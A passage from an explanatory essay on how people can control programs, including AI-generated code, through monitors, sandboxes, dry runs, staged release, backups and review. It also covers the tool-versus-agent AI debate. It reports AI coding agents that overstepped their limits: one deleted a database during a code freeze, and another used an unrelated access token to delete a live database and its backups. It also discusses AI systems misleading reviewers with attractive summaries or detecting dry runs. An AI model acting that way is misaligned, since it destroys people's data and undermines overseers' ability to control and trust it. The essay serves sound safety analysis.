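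### Monitoring compared with static analysis and rewriting

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitoring with static analysis and with *program rewriting*. A rewriting tool changes a program before it runs so that it can't break a given rule, for example by inserting a check before every write. If the original program already obeys the rule, the rewritten one must behave the same way.

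| Method | A rule it can enforce exactly | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The program stops within 100 steps | If the rule is undecidable, it has to refuse some good programs |
| Monitoring | The program never writes to the boot sector, the part of a disk that starts the computer | It slows the program down and may stop it halfway through a job |
| Rewriting | The program behaves as if a certain secret file didn't exist | People have to trust the rewriting tool |

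No monitor can enforce the secret-file rule exactly, because the rule depends on comparing what the program does with what it would have done if the file weren't there. A rewriting tool can enforce it easily by changing the command that lists the folder's contents so that the list leaves out the secret file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program can no longer react to it, so the tool doesn't need to determine which kind of program it is rewriting.

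Hamlen and colleagues also found that a monitor can't act in time to enforce some rules that meet Schneider's conditions. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. If the first program then uses the resource again, two programs are already using it at once by the time the monitor detects the problem. To prevent this, the monitor would have had to determine, when the first program signaled, whether that program would ever use the resource again, which is undecidable.

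Monitoring avoids the need for prediction only if the monitor can block the harmful step. If a program tries to send a password to an outside company, a monitor on the user's computer can block the message, but once the message is sent, the monitor can't control what the company does with the password.

### Least privilege and sandboxes

The *principle of least privilege* is that a program should have only the access it needs for its task. A script that renames photos needs to read and rename files in one folder. It doesn't need the internet, the user's passwords or permission to delete anything.

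This assumes that someone knows what the task requires and that the system offers permissions that fit it. Schneider notes that operating systems often offer only coarse ones. Even a narrow permission can be enough to do harm. With permission to rename photos but not to delete them, the script can still destroy one, because on Linux and macOS Python's basic rename command replaces any file that already has the new name, without warning. If the script names each photo after the minute in which the user took it, and the user took two in the same minute, the second replaces the first.

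A sandbox enforces such limits from outside the program, without having to predict quickly what the program will do. In the worst case, no always-correct check is much faster than running the program up to the time limit. The sandbox must cover every route by which the program could affect anything else, and the program must not be able to alter the sandbox. Isolation is itself software and can fail, as it did in AI laboratories in 2026.

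A sandbox is also limited in what it can exclude. A program that updates a customer database must be able to change it, and a sandbox that allows this can't block wrong changes unless someone has given it a rule that separates them from correct ones.

### Dry runs

In a *dry run*, a program runs without changing anything and lists the changes it would have made. For the photo script, the list might contain 1,000 old names and 1,000 new ones. A user may miss two identical new names, but a simple search will find them. Whether a program will ever produce duplicate names is undecidable in general, but checking a particular list for duplicates is easy.

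The real run may differ from the dry run, because someone could add photos in between or the program could behave differently on another date. A program written to deceive could also detect the dry run and behave well until it was over. It is safer to approve the list of changes and have a simple tool carry out exactly those, without running the program again.

In *Intent-Driven Computing*, McCann (2026) builds a programming language on a similar idea. Its programs can perform any computation but can't act directly. They produce *intents*, finite descriptions of proposed actions, such as "refund this customer $80". A separate system checks each intent against a set of rules, records its decision, and then allows the action, refuses it or refers it to someone with authority. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out these checks, because the rules apply to finite pieces of data, not to the program's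 behaviour.

The difficulty then becomes writing good rules. McCann's example is an AI agent that handles 200 refund requests a day. If the only rule is that no refund may exceed $100, the agent can pay out $20,000 a day without breaking it. A rule limiting the daily total would need a record of earlier refunds, which McCann's system can supply.

A company can also use the records to test a proposed rule, by applying it to last week's intents and seeing which ones the rule would have blocked. McCann notes that if a decision depended on the state of a database, the company must have recorded that state or be able to reconstruct it. This test doesn't show what the program would have done next if the system had refused one of its requests.

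Many programs can't complete a dry run because they need replies from outside. A program that books the cheapest flight has to ask airlines for prices, and one that reserves a seat before paying has to make the reservation before it can continue. Hamlen and colleagues mention a theoretical monitor that holds back all of a program's actions until it finishes, then releases or discards them together. This monitor can enforce any computable rule, but only if every program eventually finishes.

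### Staged release

In a *staged release*, engineers give a new program to a small share of machines or users first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This helps only if a fault appears during the first stage and somebody notices it.

Suppose a program runs a million times a day and fails on one run in 10,000, independently of the other runs. If the first stage of a rollout covers 1% of runs, or 10,000 a day, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% on the first day and 95% within three days. A short stage is a good way to catch this sort of fault, but a program that deletes the wrong backups after 30 days will pass a three-day stage however many machines it runs on.

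Other faults depend on how many machines have the new version. Suppose each machine runs one copy of a program, which opens ten connections to a database that accepts 5,000. With ten machines, the copies use 100 connections and everything works. When engineers extend the release to 1,000 machines, the copies try to open 10,000 connections, and half of those attempts fail. The ten-machine stage couldn't have produced this failure, though someone who measured how many connections each copy opened could have predicted it.

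Staged release also does not protect the people in the first stage. IBM's *We broke the cloud here's how we fixed it* describes a faulty release that reached only the company's Sydney region before engineers halted it. Snapshots, which are saved copies of a disk, can depend on one another in a chain. With the faulty release, if a customer deleted a snapshot from the middle of a chain, the chain became unusable, and customers in Sydney lost data.

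### Backups and rollback

A rollback restores only the earlier code. Any records the newer version corrupted stay corrupted, so people often need a backup of the data too.

A backup has to be recent and out of the program's reach, and somebody has to notice the damage in time. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and a program silently corrupts a record, then 45 days later every remaining backup contains the corrupted version. Even a successful restoration loses the legitimate changes made since the backup. Restoring last night's copy of a shop's database, for example, removes this morning's orders along with the damage.

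Rollback depends on the older version still working with everything that has changed since, and on engineers being able to install it quickly. They couldn't quickly roll back Microsoft's July change, which was already months old.

Some effects, such as a sent e-mail, can't be limited or undone once they happen. A trader who has bought the wrong shares can sell them again, but only in a new trade at a new price. A program that deletes a backup removes the copy needed to restore the data. Useful protection against such effects comes before they are final, and its simplest form is a delay. An e-mail system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes, and a storage company can mark data as deleted but erase it two days later. The delay helps if someone notices the mistake in time.

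### Two deleted databases

Danilchenko's *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* recounts how, in July 2025, an AI agent from the coding company Replit destroyed a software founder's database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent could still delete the database. Removing the agent's permission to change the live database during that period would have enforced the freeze.

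*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes a deletion on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Crane, the company's founder, writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a *staging environment*, a separate setup for testing. It ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage, at the cloud company Railway.

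To do this, the agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. An access token works like a password. Crane had created this one to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation. The volume held the company's live database and Railway's backups of it, and a single command deleted both in nine seconds. The most recent other backup was three months old.

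Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit what a token could do. According to Plushcap's summary of Railway's post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token covered the whole account, and Railway wants to make it easier to choose the right scope. This suggests that narrower tokens existed. Either way, the agent had far more access than its task required.

The programming interface the agent used also had no delay before deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the interface deleted volumes immediately, whereas Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had asked about a volume deleted on 13 April. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within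 ten minutes of the agent's deletion, so a 48-hour delay would have given him ample time to undo it.

PocketOS had written safeguards, including an instruction to the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. An AI model can act against its instructions, but it can't delete a volume using a token that lacks permission to do so. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be right, but a model's later explanation of its action is weak evidence of what caused it.

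Nobody reviewed the command before it ran. A reviewer would have seen at once that it deleted a volume. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so the reviewer would have had to look it up to learn that it held live data and its backups.

Crane first restored the three-month-old backup and helped customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. According to Tom's Hardware, he announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. The recovery came too late for people who arrived to collect rental cars on Saturday 25 April and found that the businesses had no record of them. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

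## Does the person who runs the program control it?

Long before AI systems could write useful programs, people argued about whether users control an AI system that only makes suggestions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, discussed the question over several weeks by phone and e-mail (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They disagreed about the value of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of very capable AI.

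### The debate over tool AI

Karnofsky had in mind a system that worked like Google Maps. The user enters a destination, gets a route, and can then change the destination or ask for a different road. Google Maps doesn't drive the car. Slightly simplified, his sketch of the program was:

```text
goal = work out what the user wants
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = how well the outcome meets the goal
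report the action with the highest score
```

The last line displays the action without carrying it out. Karnofsky wrote that the system could suggest rewriting itself or building another AI, but couldn't do either. He later called such a system a *tool AI*, as opposed to an agent.

Tallinn replied that it would be easy to turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that keeps asking for the best next action and carries out each answer. Karnofsky thought this was probably true. Developers build today's coding agents in much the same way, by putting a language model in a loop.

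Tallinn also asked whether the obvious way to make the tool more powerful was to ask it how to improve its own source code. Karnofsky answered "Maybe," but argued that human intelligence came from millions of years of trial and error, so a system might be able to cure every disease and still not know how to improve its own predictions. He expected its owner to ask for medicines or weapons first. If developers did ask for improvements, they could treat the answers as suggestions, like a route on a map.

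But a route is much easier to judge than new source code for an AI system. The suggested code is a generated program, and the developer who reads it has to work out how the improved system will behave. This is already happening. Claude wrote most of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and some of that code presumably helps to build Claude's successors.

Tallinn also asked what the system would do if someone asked it something extremely hard, such as whether a particular program halts. He wanted the designers to explain what would stop it from causing harm while it worked out the answer. A sandbox might prevent this harm, but reading the answer before acting on it can't, because the harm would occur before there was an answer to read.

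Tallinn thought the chance that things would go as Karnofsky expected was below 10%, and probably below 1%. For that to happen, the first very capable AI would have to be a tool and do no harm while producing its answers, and nobody could use it to build a more dangerous kind of system.

### Plans that the user can't check

Yudkowsky (2012) of the Singularity Institute answered Karnofsky the following year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, disputing the claim that software normally advises people and waits for their decision. A car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell too quickly for anyone to approve each order. Current coding tools can wait for approval or act without it, depending on their settings.

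His more important objection concerned the last line of Karnofsky's sketch, which reports the action to the user. Suppose the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn. The full explanation for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Or suppose an AI system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer. At the time, people couldn't work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as the system predicted.

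In the second example, scientists could make the protein and test it before giving it to a patient. An action that people can try safely is easier to control than one they have to get right the first time, even if they understand neither.

Requiring plans that the user can understand could still fail to prevent harm. In an example Yudkowsky adapts from a commenter, someone asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system gives them an easily understood report that they will soon die of it, because it predicts that they will then end their life, which would get rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also admits that he hadn't made much progress in stating precisely what people gain by having a human approve each suggestion.

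Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that a useful plan might be a long list of commands to type, and probably won't be labelled "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". The user therefore has to rely on the system's summary of what the commands will achieve. If the system chooses summaries that people will approve of, it could describe a terrible plan attractively. Asking people which summary they prefer doesn't help, because they don't know what the summaries describe. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, lists a related worry, that a system might manipulate its users into asking it easier questions.

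A commenter on *Tools versus agents* objected that a tool reports the plans with the highest scores, and that nothing favours misleading reports unless the scores depend on how people react to them. This is a good reply to Armstrong's argument about an idealised tool. But developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the commenter's assumption that scores don't depend on reactions may not hold for these models, though this doesn't show that they deceive people.

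Someone reviewing a generated program can at least compare the AI system's description with the code. If a script is described as only reading customer records but contains a delete command, the reviewer can ask why. They shouldn't approve the program based on the description alone.

Yudkowsky later made a broader claim in the essay *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022, last updated May 2025). He argues that people can't tell by inspecting a very capable system's output whether the consequences will be good, because the system considers options they wouldn't think of and its output takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands. For example, someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner without seeing why the air comes out cold.

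He adds that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI system's actions, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that no output people could check would be powerful enough to save the world.

This is plausible if "check" means foreseeing every effect, but people rarely do that even for ordinary software. They usually want to know something narrower, which a very capable system can sometimes make easy to establish. For example, a computer can check a Lean proof however clever the system that found it. Unlike a proof, which only has to be correct, the plans Yudkowsky has in mind have to turn out well in the world, so his argument applies more to them than to a 200-line script.

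### The argument from unpredictability

The sceptical argument about generated programs can be put like this:

1. To control a program, a person has to know what it will do.
2. Reading a program can't tell a person what it will do.
3. Therefore, a person who reads a program and then runs it doesn't control it.

The second premise is false as a general claim, because Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from knowing what a particular program will do. The evidence supports the weaker claim that people who read a program often miss something important. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment missed about 40% of the faults in small programs, and Microsoft's engineers could not have learned from reading code how much traffic their servers would receive on 12 November.

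The first premise is also too strong. As in the Goldbach example, a runtime monitor can protect a file from a program whose behavior nobody can predict. The user needs to know that the file matters and that a program might delete it, or they wouldn't tell the monitor to protect it. That also takes foresight, but it is much easier than predicting what the program will do.

A better version of the argument is about individual effects rather than whole programs. A person doesn't control an effect if they neither foresee it nor have a way to prevent or reverse it. Some generated programs will have such effects, even when a person has read them carefully. This argument is sound, but it matters much more for a change to thousands of shared servers than for a script that renames photos.

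The person may still be responsible for those effects, as contributors to the Linux kernel are for the AI-generated code they submit. But a rule that makes someone responsible for a failure isn't evidence that they could have prevented it.

### Human-written code has the same limits

Defenders of code review can reply that none of this is specific to AI. Rice's theorem applies to programs regardless of who wrote them, and people missed a flaw in OpenBSD's human-written code for 27 years. If the argument proved that nobody controls a generated program, it would also prove that nobody has controlled a human-written program of similar complexity.

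This is a good answer to anyone who relies on the theorem alone, but two practical differences remain. The first is the volume of code. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment read about 80 lines an hour. At that pace, a person needs two and a half hours to read a 200-line script that an AI system can write in minutes.

The volume of generated code also affects who understands it. A person who writes a program has normally worked through it and can answer questions about it later. When an AI system generates the program, the reviewer may be the first person to try to understand it. The reviewer can ask the AI system questions, but then has to check its answers too.

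The other difference is a gap in ability between the writer and the reader. A better programmer can often write simpler code, so the gap isn't always a disadvantage. It causes trouble when the task requires a method the reader can't follow, or when the writer is trying to hide something. Someone reviewing a colleague's work can often assume that neither is true, and the colleague has a job and a reputation to lose. It is less clear that reviewers can assume this about an AI system, especially one much better than they are at programming.

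### Is checking easier than producing?

Reviewers only have to check a program, which many people think is easier than writing it. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though a person can quickly check whether it works. That check covers only what a visitor sees, so it wouldn't reveal that the site was also sending users' private messages to a stranger.

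Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that the intuition that checking is easier than solving comes from a special set of problems. Computer scientists use the name *NP*, roughly, for problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Most of them believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But because NP includes only problems that are easy to check, we can infer little from it about other problems. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. Anyone can do it, but checking whether any given program halts is the halting problem.

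Critics replied in the comments that this compares producing an easy example with judging a hard one. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall would find a pile of 6.0000001 inches very hard to judge, but can ask for a taller one. Another commenter made the same point about Rice's theorem, saying that if he asked for a program that halts and couldn't tell whether the one he received did, he would send it back.

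Sound checkers work the same way, and many websites do something similar. It is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML, the language of web pages, is harmless, so these sites let visitors post only in a simpler notation.

The producer of a generated program can also make it easier to check by supplying a proof. Multiplying two primes is easy, but telling whether a very long number is the product of two primes is much harder. Even 8,051 takes some searching. If the person who made the number adds "83 × 97", anyone can check the answer with a pencil.

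Reviewers can send back programs they're unsure about, but this works less well when a program looks clear and isn't, because a wrongly confident reviewer will run it. A commenter on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), expects a good reviewer to make such mistakes rarely. The reading experiments are less encouraging, though the programs in them weren't written to be easy to check.

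The critics' best evidence about deliberate deception comes from the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. One critic who looked at some of the results found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. This suggests using a second AI system to review the code. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes having one model point out possible bugs in code written by another, because judging a reported bug is much easier for a person than finding it.

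This is a promising way to find faults but, like testing, it can't show that none are left. A team could plant known faults in some programs and count how many the second model reports, but the result might not apply to other kinds of faults.

In the later post, Wentworth argues that people often don't know what to look for. He says most of the goods in his house turn out, on close study, to have flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. He thinks the same would happen if people delegated research to AI systems. He attributes the opposite view, that checking is generally easy, to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A commenter replied that Christiano claims only that, in many important cases, evaluating a piece of work takes less effort than producing work of the same complexity.

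Both could be right. Checking a program may take a tenth of the effort of writing it and still take longer than the reviewer has. For most programs, the reviewer needs to find only the flaws that would do serious harm, and the dispute about checking in general doesn't settle whether they can.

### Control that rests on correction

A person can also control a program by correcting it. Even Armstrong, who thinks a tool AI would be only slightly safer than an agent, accepts that this matters. If a plan involved killing people one at a time, its users would become suspicious after the first or second death and stop. He expects a tool AI to produce only plans that people can't stop, or won't want to stop until it is too late.

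Correction doesn't help with effects that nobody can reverse. Tallinn thought the sudden arrival of a superintelligence would be dangerous because people would have no time to react and no way to undo it. Ordinary software has irreversible effects on a smaller scale, such as the cancelled operations during Microsoft's outage. Relying on correction therefore still requires someone to identify these effects before the program runs.

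Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control happens before or during an operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either sets policy or happens afterwards, when people detect failures, repair the damage and create incentives to avoid a repeat. They argue that oversight can prevent a failure only through control. By their definitions, a monitor that blocks a forbidden write is control, while restoring a backup the next day is oversight. A company that reviews its AI-generated code only after an incident has oversight of the code but not control.

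### What rules ask of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers people who oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, and be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop it safely.

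The article's standard for control requires permission and correction, but only limited foresight. The overseer has to know what the system is good and bad at, but doesn't have to predict everything it will do. This is sensible, because nobody could meet a standard that required complete prediction.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding assistants aren't on the list, so most people who review generated programs have no duties under Article 14.

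Companies also make their own rules. In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted code changes. The company denied that AI-written code had caused the outages.

Requiring another person's permission may not add much foresight. In the reading experiments, experience was only weakly related to the number of faults people found. But senior engineers may know more about the servers and services around the code, which mattered in several of the failures described earlier. They also need enough time, because if eight colleagues each submit a 200-line script every day, reading each day's scripts at 80 lines an hour takes 20 hours.

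### A script that moves customer records

Suppose a small company asks an AI system for a script to move 100,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The script has 200 lines, and this is the part that matters most:

```python
for c in old.customers():
    new.add(id=c.id, name=c.name, email=c.email,
            joined=day_month_year(c.joined))

if new.count() == old.count():
    old.delete_all()
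```

The script copies each record and converts the date the customer joined. If both databases then have the same number of records, it deletes the old ones.

A careful reader will see that the last two lines are dangerous. Equal counts don't show that the records are correct, because a record with the wrong date still counts as one record. But some of the possible problems depend on facts that aren't in the script:

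- Some of the old records may have American dates, with the month first. The script would then turn 3 April, written 04/03, into 4 March.
- The new database may automatically send a welcome e-mail to every customer the script adds.
- Customers may still be able to change their details during the move. If someone changes their address after the script copies their record but before it deletes the old one, the change is lost and the counts still match.

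Testing is unusually effective here because the script has to work on only one set of data. The company can run it on a copy of all 100,000 records and compare every field with its correct value, so it doesn't need to rely on a sample and the rule of three. It needs an independent source for the correct dates, such as the original sign-up forms. A small sample could easily miss the problem. If 1% of the records have American dates, a test on ten random records has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

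A test on a copy could still miss the e-mails if the copy has e-mail turned off. It would also miss the lost changes, because nobody updates their address in a copy.

A proof would cover records on which nobody has tested the script. The company might ask for a proof that the script deletes the old records only after each one has a correct match in the new database. The script above doesn't meet this specification, so the AI system would first have to replace the comparison of counts with a comparison of records, and prevent changes during the move. But if the specification assumes that every date has the day first, the American dates will still be wrong even though the proof is valid.

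A sandbox can limit the script to the two databases, and a backup kept out of the script's reach can restore the old records. Neither stops the new database from sending e-mails, because the database runs outside the sandbox.

| What the person has | What they may truthfully claim | What they may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| A careful reading only | "I know what the main steps are, and I found no other command that deletes records." | That every record will be correct, or that running the script has no other effects |
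| Tests on a full copy | "On yesterday's data, every field arrived correctly." | That the live run will go the same way if the data or settings have changed |
| A checked proof for the corrected script | "It deletes the old records only after each has a match that meets the specification, if the databases behave as the proof assumes." | That the specification has the right date format, or that no e-mails will go out |
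| A sandbox and a tested backup | "The script can directly change only these two databases, and we can restore the old records as they were at midnight." | That the new records are correct, or that anyone can recall an e-mail |

The company can also change the task so that it has less to predict. It can turn off the welcome e-mails and stop customers from changing their details during the move. It can also remove the last two lines of the script and keep the old database for 90 days. Someone then has to decide separately whether to delete the old records, but by then customers will have used the new ones and reported at least some of the mistakes.
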